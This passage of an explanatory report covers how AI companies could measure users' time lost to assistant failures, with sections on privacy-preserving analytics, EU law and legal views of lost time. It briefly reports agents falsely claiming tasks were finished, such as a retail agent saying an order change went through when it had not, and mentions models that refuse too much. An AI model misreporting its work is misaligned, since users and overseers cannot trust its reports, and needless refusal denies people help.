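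A company wouldn't have to collect all this from everyone. It could ask a few hundred volunteers to record their screens. It could then time the breakdowns in the recordings by hand and calculate the mean number of minutes for each kind. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in a similar way in METR's first trial. The company could then multiply each mean by the number of breakdowns of that kind in its logs. It should use means rather than medians so that rare long cases count in full. In *SWE-chat*, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or longer.

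The result would be an estimate of gross wasted time. To estimate net time loss, the company would also need to know how long the work would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI points out that some AI-written code could have been too expensive to reproduce by hand.

Keeping separate averages for different kinds of breakdown would matter most when the mix is changing. An agent that uses the wrong command usually gets an error message at once, but if it falsely reports that the work is finished, the developer may build on something broken. Suppose an update reduces the number of breakdowns from 100 to 80, but more of them are false reports, and the average time lost to each one rises from five minutes to seven. The company would count 20% fewer breakdowns, but its users would lose 560 minutes instead of 500.

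## What the signals miss and misread

The studies of coding agents counted trouble only when the developer objected in the chat. That leaves out people who read a useless answer and leave without complaining, and people who believe a wrong one. User ratings don't fully solve the problem, because people can be pleased with a conversation that failed and annoyed by one that helped them.

### Failures without a complaint

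An *invisible failure* is one after which the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for such failures in 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the public WildChat collection. They used language models to label the conversations, and 63% were labelled as containing a failure. Of these, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed, meaning that the user objected to some problems and missed others. A company that looked only for complaints would have noticed about a fifth of the failed conversations.

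Much of this silence occurred because the user left after one message in 63% of the conversations (by coincidence the same percentage), so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, only 50% of the failures were invisible. If none of the single-message conversations counted as a visible failure, they account for about 36,000 of the 62,557 failures.

The label "invisible failure" also covers both users who notice the answer is useless and leave, and users who notice nothing and may lose time later. A count of invisible failures therefore can't be converted directly into lost time or frustration.

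The most common type was the *walkaway*, in which the conversation stops with the user's goal unresolved and no complaint. The classifier's instructions list four signs of a walkaway:

- the user's goal is unresolved
- the last answer doesn't fully meet the need
- the user sends no further message
- the conversation has no natural ending

The last two also fit many successful chats, so labeling a chat requires judging whether the answer was good enough for a user who may have stated only some of their needs.

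When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 labeled 10,000 conversations from their transcripts, they agreed on whether to apply the walkaway label in 49% of cases. Their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.16. Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each conversation with smaller signals, such as a factual error or a user abandoning the thread. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose their labels from a short summary of these tags, without reading the conversation, they agreed on 91% of walkaway decisions, with a kappa of 0.81.

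This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both annotators read the same summary and would tend to agree even where it was wrong. Agreement on the tags was lower, with a kappa of 0.55 for whether the answer had missed the user's intent and 0.48 for whether it had delivered too little. These figures also compare models with other models, and nobody asked the users. Some walkaways are probably good abandonment, but the labels can't show how many.

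Models have improved a lot since 2024. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four newer models answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is probably real, although Opus 4.6 was grading its own answers and those of similarly capable models, and may have missed mistakes that it would make itself. The continued invisibility means little, because no user read the new answers and so nobody could have objected to them.

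Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers may be slower to use than the original ones. The models tagged 27.9% of them as giving more than the user needed, compared with 17.2% of the original answers. Overlong answers take longer to read, but users may not think that worth a complaint. The annotators barely agreed on this tag beyond chance (kappa 0.10), so the increase is weak evidence.

### Why users say nothing

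Users rarely correct an assistant even when they notice a problem. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in only 3.9% of them. Their own interviews suggest four reasons, which they call feedback barriers:

- **Common ground:** the assistant keeps losing track of the goal, so correcting it seems pointless.
- **Verifiability:** checking whether the assistant has followed a correction takes too much effort.
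- **Communication:** the user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness:** a useful correction needs more detail than the user wants to type.

Several of the five inexperienced users hadn't known that they could correct the assistant. One experienced user gave up within 15 to 20 minutes on tasks that weren't working. Another probably wouldn't try a type of task that had previously taken seven prompts, and conversation logs can't include tasks that users never bring to the assistant.

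A product's design also affects how much feedback users give. In a second study, 20 people wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with a modified version that let them comment on particular passages, undo changes and open a panel where the model generated clarifying questions. They gave more and better feedback with the modified version. A company that added these tools might record more corrections even if its assistant made no more mistakes than before.

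Practice also matters. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to rate how skilfully the user worked with the AI in each of about 21,000 WildChat conversations, from minimal to high fluency. The last two rows below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
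| Share of those failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 21 | 14 |

Counting complaints would make the assistant look about 13 times worse for the skilled users, although they had fewer invisible failures. They also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users.

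The comparison is partly circular because the model rated users' skill from the same conversations and counted refining and questioning answers as signs of skill. Those behaviors also make failures visible, so the table is better evidence about styles of conversation than about kinds of people. Even so, a product that attracted more users who question its answers would record more complaints without having become worse.

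A model might in principle read an assistant's work and infer what a silent user thought of it. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, using a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user's interests. In 90-minute sessions, 21 users were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced, but they found nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed. For example, the tool sometimes overstated how much the user knew. Language models used to predict the users' ratings never did better than always guessing the most common rating. Personalised research may be an unusually hard case because it depends so much on what the user already knows and wants.

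### Satisfied users and failed tasks

Companies often test customer-service agents by having one language model play the customer and another score the conversation. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper by three Amazon researchers, examined whether satisfaction with such conversations is related to whether the agent did its job. The agents handled simulated retail and airline tasks, such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. An automatic check, based mainly on the shop's or airline's database, determined whether the agent had completed each task.

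Three people rated 150 of these conversations from 1 to 7. They could see the messages but not the agent's actions in the database or the result of the check. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or more as satisfied.

| | Conversations | Failed tasks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters satisfied | 40 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Raters not satisfied | 110 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 150 | 86 | 57.3% |

The failure rate was almost exactly the same whether or not the raters were satisfied. Only 40 conversations were rated satisfactory, so the true failure rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, and a modest link between satisfaction and success is still possible. But across all 150 conversations, satisfaction correlated slightly negatively with success (−0.15). Ratings of tone, clarity and helpfulness predicted success no better.

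In one conversation, the customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to the same purple shirt. The agent reported that both changes had gone through, and the raters gave it an average of 5.5. But one pending order had never changed, which a real customer would probably have found out when the parcel arrived.

Raters also gave high scores to an agent that stopped too soon. The researchers had deliberately impaired some versions of the agent, including one that could take only six steps before the conversation was cut off. That version completed none of its tasks, yet its average rating was 4.64, compared with 4.15 for the standard version, which completed 67%. The six-step version's individual messages still seemed helpful. Three other impaired versions had limits on message length that could cut off a confirmation halfway through, and their average ratings were between 2.69 and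 3.12. People apparently noticed broken messages more readily than missing results. These averages come from few conversations, so the exact order of the versions isn't reliable.

The study's design contributed to the gap between satisfaction and success. The raters were not waiting for orders of their own, and their instructions told them to judge how the service felt, regardless of what had happened behind the scenes. The sample also contained an unusually large share of failures. But a survey at the end of a real chat has a similar weakness if the customer fills it in before finding out whether the order is right.

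Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar problem in a separate set of maths-tutoring conversations. Twelve of the 31 conversations that people had rated at least 8 out of 10 contained a wrong answer. One problem asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and received 10 out of 10. A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct, but without the error rate for lower-rated conversations, we can't tell whether the ratings helped to find mistakes.

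One study compared two ways of using a model to score about 3,700 conversations from 25 versions of various agents, in which 40.2% of the tasks failed. The model did better when it could see what the agent had done.

| Role given to the judge | What it could see | Failure rate among conversations it approved | How often it scored a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shopper | Messages only | 32.7% | 49% |
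| Operations supervisor | Messages, the customer's goal and the agent's actions | 20.0% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The supervisor could compare what the agent promised with the changes it had made, while the shopper had to trust what the agent said. The supervisor was also instructed to consider whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task, so access to the record may not explain the whole difference.

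The supervisor still approved 292 failed conversations. In a smaller comparison with the human raters, 47.6% of the conversations it approved had failed, so the 20% figure won't hold for every mix of tasks. It also gave the worse agent the higher score in 31% of pairs where the two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points. A company deciding whether a new release is slightly better than the last one will often face differences that small.

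A log can show, without extra work, whether a conversation ended normally. This check would have caught the agent that stopped after six steps, but it would have missed 96.5% of the failures in the larger set, because those conversations ended normally.

### Effort that improves the result

In a Microsoft Research experiment, an assistant's extra demands improved people's work, but tasks also took longer, frustration was higher and ratings were lower. Those three signals normally suggest that an assistant has got worse. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs with AI, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a company.

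For the first brief, about half the participants used an ordinary chat beside an editable document. The others also worked through planning panels, where they answered questions about the intended reader, the message and the desired outcome, then chose from options for the analysis, the structure and the points to cover before the AI wrote a draft. Everyone used the ordinary chat for the second brief.

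| | Ordinary chat throughout | Planning panels for the first brief |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Frustration during the first brief (1–10) | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Time on the second brief | 10.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Remembered the first topic three days later | 45.6% | 64.6% |
| Remembered the second topic three days later | 38.0% | 54.4% |

People who used the panels rated the AI about a third of a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale and felt less in control, but their first briefs scored higher. The difference was 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 when a language model calibrated on human ratings scored the briefs, and 0.44 when human raters scored a smaller sample. The human raters saw the original formatting, and briefs written with the panels had more headings, so presentation may explain part of the larger difference they found.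 The panels probably improved the writing, but it isn't clear by how much.

Whether that was worth 11 extra minutes is debatable. Over both briefs, the group with the panels spent 38.6 minutes on average, 43% more than the other group. But on the second brief they scored slightly higher again (by 0.07 points) in about the same time and gave the AI clearer instructions, so some of the extra time on the first brief may have served as training. The benefit would have to last much longer than one more brief to make up for the extra time, and the experiment didn't test that.

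The memory results warrant some caution because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey, which asked only what the topics had been. Still, someone who looked only at the first task's times and ratings would have had no reason to keep the panels.

Extra effort doesn't always improve the work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared flattering and objective AI feedback on people's writing. People with objective feedback added about 15 words to their drafts on average, while the other groups added 7 to 9. The quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably between groups.

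The study of 24 people in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* compared six deliberate obstacles in short writing tasks. The chatbot did one of the following:

- required prompts of at least 20 words and kept its replies to about half the prompt's length
- asked users to draft their own answer before it replied
- showed its reply only while they held down four keys
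- hid the reply again every 15 seconds
- wrote only one sentence at a time
- answered only with questions

All six made the task slower and more frustrating than an ordinary chatbot did. The task took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. The word minimum added the most time, 3.41 minutes, and raised frustration the most. Some participants got around the minimum by padding their prompts with repeated letters or pasting in the chatbot's earlier text. One participant called losing access to a reply before finishing it "a waste of time."

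The chatbot that only asked questions added almost as much time (2.96 minutes), but people remembered far more of what they had written, with an average recall score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot. Asking people to draft an answer first caused the smallest rise in frustration but did not improve recall. Frustration was therefore a poor guide to whether an obstacle had helped.

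The participants also wrote one piece without AI. On average, this was faster than using the chatbot with any of the six obstacles, and it produced the best recall (0.88) and the strongest sense of owning the text. For paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, not using the chatbot would have been a better way to get these benefits than adding obstacles. The study didn't compare the quality of the writing, so the obstacles might have had advantages that it didn't measure.

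An obstacle can help by making people think or simply by making them wait. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment to separate these two effects. In one version, people unlock the AI's help by engaging with the task, and in the other they wait a similar length of time whatever they do. If both versions produced equally good work, the thinking requirement would have added nothing beyond the delay.

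### Combining checks, logs and follow-up

Different signals go wrong in different ways, so a second signal can sometimes catch what the first one misses.

| Signal | What it can detect | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and corrections | Failures that users notice and mention | Changes of mind | Users who leave quietly or believe a wrong answer |
| Similar requests in quick succession | Repeated failed attempts | New requests that resemble the last one | Retries in another chat or in very different words |
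| Leaving after an answer | Possible abandonment | Users who got what they needed | Users who stay and keep failing |
| Time on task | Slow work | Useful planning and checking | Quick wrong answers |
| Satisfaction ratings | How the conversation felt | Irritation at effort that helped | Pleasant conversations that failed |
| A model reading the transcript | Problems that appear in the text | Answers that break the model's own standards but suit the user | Errors that appear only outside the chat |
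| Outcome checks | Whether the result meets set requirements | Good results that the check didn't allow for | Lost time, frustration and unstated needs |
| Follow-up days later | Errors found after the chat and time spent on repairs | Problems that the assistant didn't cause | People who don't reply or never find the error |

Checking outcomes is the best way to find interactions that were pleasant for the user but failed at the task, but it works only for tasks with testable results. Even when the result passes, the check doesn't show whether the user needed one attempt or ten, so a company would still need logs to estimate the time spent.

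The company should check a random sample of conversations without complaints as well as those with them. In an invented example, an assistant has 100,000 conversations in a month, and 5,000 contain a complaint. Reviewers find that 80% of the complaints they sample involve a real failure, which implies 4,000 failures. They also check 400 conversations without complaints and find failures in 40. If that 10% rate holds for all 95,000 such conversations, they contain another 9,500 failures, more than twice the number found through complaints. With a sample of 400, the figure could plausibly be from about 7,000 to 12,700, but a rough estimate is better than assuming that every conversation without a complaint went well.

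To help estimate how much time users lose to these failures, the company could ask them a few days later whether they had used the result, whether they had found anything wrong with it, and how long they had spent fixing it. Suppose users lose five minutes to each visible failure, during the chat, and four minutes to each quiet one, mostly afterwards. They would then lose 20,000 minutes to visible failures and 38,000 to quiet ones.

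The answers would still depend on memory, and many people wouldn't reply. Only about half the participants in the Microsoft experiment answered the survey three days later, even with a chance of winning an extra payment. If people who had wasted an afternoon were more likely to reply than people who had forgotten the conversation, the average loss would be too high. The company could reduce this problem by comparing the outcome checks for people who replied with those for people who didn't.

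## What privacy allows telemetry to record

A company has to know who people are and what they asked if it wants to ask them a few days later how long they spent fixing an answer. It needs the same information to notice that someone gave up in one chat and tried again in another. The best record of wasted time would cover each person's attempts across sessions and days, including what they did in other programs. It would also show when they work, what they find hard, and possibly that they had asked about a medical symptom or a divorce.

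Companies can collect less than this in several ways.

| Design | What the company receives | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs with consent | Whole conversations, linked to a person | Retries across chats, and time spent if people also record their screens | People who refuse |
| Event counts without text | Records such as "stop button pressed" | Trends in interruptions and regenerated answers | Whether anything went wrong |
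| On-device analysis | A short result from the user's phone or computer | Retries across chats on the same device | Problems that only a large model would recognise |
| Aggregated reading by a model | Totals, and descriptions of groups of conversations | How common different kinds of failure are | Individual histories, retries in new chats and rare failures |

Raw logs give the best evidence, but people need to know what they are agreeing to. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of an AI tool's interviews with 1,250 professionals. Li (2026) points out that the release relied on the participants' consent, but that Anthropic did not disclose the full consent process. The tool's privacy policy lets Anthropic combine people's answers with their other account data for aggregated analysis, and share the answers with selected researchers or journalists. Removing names from a log doesn't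 always protect people, since a few details about a project or an illness can identify someone.

Event counts reveal much less. For example, a program could record that a message contained swearing and then discard the message. The company could not then check whether the user was angry with the assistant or pleased with it. Even counts can be revealing if the company stores them by account, because a list of the times when someone pressed "stop" shows when they were working.

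On-device analysis keeps the conversation on the user's phone or computer. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) write that the models that fit on a device are less capable and that running them can slow it down. Their alternative, which Google already uses, is to analyse the data in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a server whose contents the operator can't inspect. The device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. A key service, also in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on that list. A language model then summarises each upload separately, and only totals with random noise added leave the sealed area.

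Outsiders can check the published code and a public log of the permitted steps, so users don't have to rely entirely on Google's word. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of the programs or the length of the encrypted data could still leak some information. Combining the two approaches looks promising for measuring wasted time. A phone could link Monday's failed request to Tuesday's retry on the device and upload only "three attempts, nine minutes, abandoned".

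### How Clio reads conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented example of aggregated reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extract attributes.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. The spreadsheet case might become "the user wants a formula to total one region's sales". Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of messages.
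2. **Cluster.** Software converts the descriptions into numbers and groups similar ones.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Describe.** A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

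Analysts see only the groups that remain. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. A check of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to examine a random sample every month.

The 94% concerns the topics of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover judgments about users' emotions or the model's behaviour, so the figure can't be used to support a frustration score. It also warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one, so a question about wasted time needs a "nothing notable" option. Group sizes can also change when Clio analyses the same data twice, so Anthropic recommends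 fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

Clio's privacy protections remove most of what a company would need to calculate lost time. Clio treats each conversation separately, so it cannot connect a retry in a new chat to the failure before it. Each study also draws a new random sample, so monthly studies would not follow the same people. Shao and colleagues could not examine how any conversation developed because they had only grouped results.

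Rare failures disappear from Clio's results too. If a bug wasted a day for each of 20 people, Clio would probably drop their conversations because the group was too small, or merge them into a broader group. Tamkin and colleagues accept this as a limit of the method.

When Anthropic investigates abuse, it runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. The company can therefore trace individuals when it thinks the reason is good enough, but improving a product's efficiency is a much weaker reason than stopping a spam network.

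### The pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let a Stanford University lab, an Oxford University lab and METR use the tool. Anthropic (2026) reported on the pilot that August. Each group wrote its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations, without seeing the conversations themselves. Stanford's study produced the friction figures discussed earlier. Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and its early results suggest that frustration, absorption and enjoyment are related much as they are during ordinary web browsing. METR is comparing the time that successive models save in Claude Code.

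The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse Claude, but did not let it block unwelcome findings. Anthropic staff read every group description before sharing it and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of them, depending on the study.

The main scientific problem was that nobody could read the conversations to check whether the model had interpreted a question as intended. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it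 strongly suspected that the model had misinterpreted the wording.

Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try to identify users from the results. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and did not identify anyone. However, they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, which will improve privacy but hide more small groups.

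In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that this audit was demanding enough. They built a local copy of Clio, filled it with real public chats and invented medical chats, and planted conversations designed to expose one user's illness. When the attacker already knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The illnesses it named were almost always correct, and Clio's final audit often missed the leak.

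Anthropic had judged an attack with planted conversations impractical, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates or questions and that the planted chats would have to be picked at random from an enormous number of others. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The experiment shows that several imperfect safeguards can all fail at once. It doesn't show that anyone's data leaked from the pilot, and the attack exposed fewer chats on average when the dataset was large.

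### Who volunteers their conversations

WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share, matches Claude data poorly, which is a problem for any study that relies on volunteers. Anthropic describes the WildChat conversations as more casual and creative than ordinary Claude use, and Tamkin and colleagues found that many were requests for image-generation prompts. In LMSYS, another public collection, more users were deliberately testing what a model could do. When a model fails such a test, the user has learned what they wanted to know and may not have wasted any time.

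The mix of tasks can change a failure rate a lot. Suppose an assistant fails in 10% of creative chats and 30% of work chats. If 80% of the volunteers' chats are creative, their failure rate is 14%. If only 30% of all users' chats are creative, the true rate is 24%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the real mix and if volunteers' work chats resemble other people's. The resemblance is doubtful because people with confidential or embarrassing work are less likely to share it. Companies' own data can have the same weakness. For METR's part of the pilot, Anthropic used Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. None of the three studies included business accounts, where much of the time lost at work would occur.

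### Adding noise to the totals

Totals can reveal a category that was hidden because it was too small. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration, 29% show medium frustration, and the figure for high frustration is hidden. Anyone can work out by subtraction that one conversation showed high frustration.

*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to results before anyone sees them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, define it as follows:

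Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as a session. M is the procedure that produces the published result, and E is any set of possible results. The formula limits how much more likely a result can be with that record than without it. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, and δ (delta) is a small amount added to the limit, which can be zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including someone's session can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

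Suppose a company wants to publish ten counts from the same sessions, including the number that users abandoned, and everyone already knows the total number of sessions. The ε values add up, so if the company divides a total of 1 equally, each count gets 0.1. One session can change a count by at most one, so the company can add Laplace noise, a standard kind, with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. This noise moves the count by less than 30 in 95% of cases.

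| Group | Sessions | Abandoned sessions | True rate | Likely range after adding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 12,000 | 12% | 11,970 to 12,030 (about 12%) |
| Users of a new feature | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 170 to 230 (17% to 23%) |
| Users with screen readers | 50 | 20 | 40% | −10 to 50 (anything from 0% to 100%) |

The noise barely affects the result for the largest group, but it makes the smallest group, people with screen readers, impossible to measure. They are also having the most trouble. The company could use its whole allowance on their count, which would narrow the range to 17–23 sessions, but then it couldn't publish the other nine counts. It could also wait until it had 5,000 sessions from people with screen readers, but they would keep losing time in the meantime.

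Hiding all of a user's sessions requires more noise than hiding one. If each user can contribute up to 20 sessions, the noise must be 20 times as large, so the likely error rises from 30 to 600 and the new feature's abandonment rate also becomes unmeasurable. Google's systems avoid this extra noise by protecting smaller units. Urania protects each conversation, and the system that Cheu and colleagues describe protects each upload, so heavy users get weaker protection overall.

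Urania adds noise to the size of each group of conversations and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes the summaries using only the most common keywords. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model leaving out private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study requests for AI images. The method also allows multiple-choice questions about each conversation, which a company could use to record whether the user had to repeat a request.

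### What European law permits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the user's consent or a legitimate interest that the user's rights don't outweigh. It also requires *purpose limitation*: the company must collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse it in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. For example, a company that records interruptions to find faults in its product can't simply start using those records to identify difficult customers.

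The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous results, but it does cover the conversations they come from, so a company still needs a legal basis for having a model read those conversations. The standard for anonymity is also strict. According to Anthropic's appendix, the test in draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities is whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about them or infer something specific about them. A file that tracks each user's retries from day to day would be hard to make anonymous under this test.

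The EU's AI Act adds a ban on AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from *biometric data*, meaning personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In its non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets the ban as also limited to inferences from biometric data.

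| What the system uses to infer frustration | Customer at home | Employee at work or student at school |
|---|---|---|
| The words someone types | Not emotion recognition under the Act | Not covered by the ban |
| Tone of voice | Allowed, but classed as high-risk | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Typing rhythm | Allowed, but classed as high-risk | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions |

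Voice and typing rhythm count as biometric because they reflect how a person speaks or moves, but the content of a written message does not. The ban also allows software to detect that someone has raised their voice, as long as it doesn't conclude that they are angry.

This distinction doesn't depend on how accurate the methods are. The Act's introduction justifies the ban partly on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable, but the tests on dissatisfied ChatGPT users showed that inferring frustration from text is unreliable too.

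The guidelines allow a call centre to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees', and the person speaking to a voice assistant at work is an employee. The ban covers suppliers of such systems as well as employers who use them, so a supplier that measured office workers' frustration from their voices would probably break it, even if it only wanted to improve the assistant. Measuring the frustration of people at home in the same way would not break the ban. The GDPR has a narrower definition of biometric data, which requires that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification, so voice recordings used in this way might not count as biometric under it.

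The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the emotion ban and the definition of biometric data unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also states that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific exceptions such as one for detecting bias.

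### When an employer sees the figures

Some people were amused to discover that Claude Code was checking messages for swearing. "An LLM company using regexes for sentiment analysis is peak irony," Alex Kim wrote. Scientific American called the check the least interesting part of the leak and gave more weight to code that hid the AI's role in writing software. But it also quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who said that even with a simple detector, "how you use that information is a separate governance question". Older internet platforms also began with small behavioural signals, which later influenced what people saw and how the platforms categorised them.

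Such data could easily end up with employers. A company that pays for a coding assistant could ask its supplier which employees swear most, interrupt most or need the most attempts. The ban on emotion recognition would not prevent this if the figures came only from typed messages. The GDPR would still apply, but consent is a weak legal basis when people are afraid to refuse their employer.

The figures would also be a poor way to judge staff, because the most skilled users in the WildChat study had more visible failures than the least skilled. A manager who ranked people by complaints could penalise the most careful ones. Once employees realised this, they would probably stop correcting the assistant in writing, and the supplier would lose its best evidence of what was going wrong.

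An average for a small team can reveal one member's figure. If a team of four averages ten interruptions a day, three members who know their own figures can together work out the fourth. The Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to analyse employees' voices for personal training if the results don't reach human resources staff or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. A supplier could apply a similar rule to typed frustration by agreeing in the contract to give employers no figures for individuals or small teams.

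## When lost time counts as a harm and how to weigh it

A company that knows how much time its assistant wastes still has to decide how much that matters. ISO treats time as a resource, so by its definitions wasting it is inefficient but not harmful. Some courts and regulators take the loss more seriously.

One reason to count lost time as a harm is that nobody can give it back. A shop can refund the price of a faulty kettle, but not the afternoon a customer spent complaining about it. *O desvio produtivo do consumidor na visão dos tribunais* (Mata, 2025) quotes a 2021 ruling from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais that calls such time an unwanted and irrecoverable cost and concludes that the seller should pay for it. That time is irrecoverable doesn't show that losing it is serious, though. Employers buy people's irrecoverable time every day, and most people consider that fair if the pay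 is good enough.

Companies also encourage people to expect success. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warns in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* that the term "AI" suggests a highly sophisticated system, even when the system may do little more than retrieve basic information. Someone who knew that a chatbot would probably fail might never have started the conversation.

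Small losses also add up. If a billion people each lost one minute a week, they would together lose about 16.7 million hours every week, about what 8,300 full-time employees work in a year. The minutes that assistants save add up the same way, so a large total loss doesn't by itself show that people would be better off without assistants.

### Where lists of AI harms put lost time

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby and colleagues reviewed computing research and sorted the harms it describes into five types:

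- **Representational:** a system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a group.
- **Allocative:** it withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or loans.
- **Quality-of-service:** it works worse for some groups than for others.
- **Interpersonal:** it damages relations between people, for example by helping someone stalk a former partner.
- **Societal:** it harms society more broadly, for example by spreading false information.

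Lost time appears under quality-of-service harms as "increased labor", meaning the extra time or effort that members of certain groups need to make a product work as well for them as it does for others. Frustration appears separately as part of the alienation people feel when a system fails to recognise how they speak or who they are.

This category is narrower than wasted time in general. It includes five minutes lost only by people with a certain accent, but not five minutes lost by everyone, because then nobody has done more work than anyone else. The taxonomy therefore supports treating unequal losses as harm but leaves open whether equal losses count. Shelby and colleagues warn that any such list can divert attention from harms it leaves out, so the omission of equal losses is a weak reason not to count them.

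Some harms also show up only across a series of interactions. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) argues that the usual tests of AI systems consistently miss harms that emerge through sustained use, and that developers should study people using their systems over time, as the medical and car industries do. In one complaint to the CFPB, for example, a bank's chat service told a customer that it would open a dispute and that a temporary credit would arrive within 48 hours. Neither happened. The customer tried again, received the same promise and was on a third chat when they complained. Someone reading either of the first two chats alone could have counted it as a success.

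AI companies can also treat unhelpful answers as a loss without calling them harmful. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states that unhelpful answers are not automatically safe. Anthropic considers the risk of excessive caution just as real as the risk of harm or dishonesty, and regards failing to help as a loss in most cases, though sometimes a justified one. The passage seems aimed mainly at models that refuse too much. But in the spreadsheet case, the model attempted the task and produced three bad formulas, and refusing sooner would have saved the user time.

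### Brazil's doctrine of lost time

Brazilian consumer law has a doctrine on lost time, which the legal scholar Marcos Dessaune set out in a 2011 book. He called it *desvio produtivo do consumidor*, roughly "the diversion of the consumer's productive time". It applies when a supplier causes a problem and avoids dealing with it, so the customer has to give up work, rest or other activities to sort it out. Dessaune argues that the supplier should then pay for the lost time as well as the original fault.

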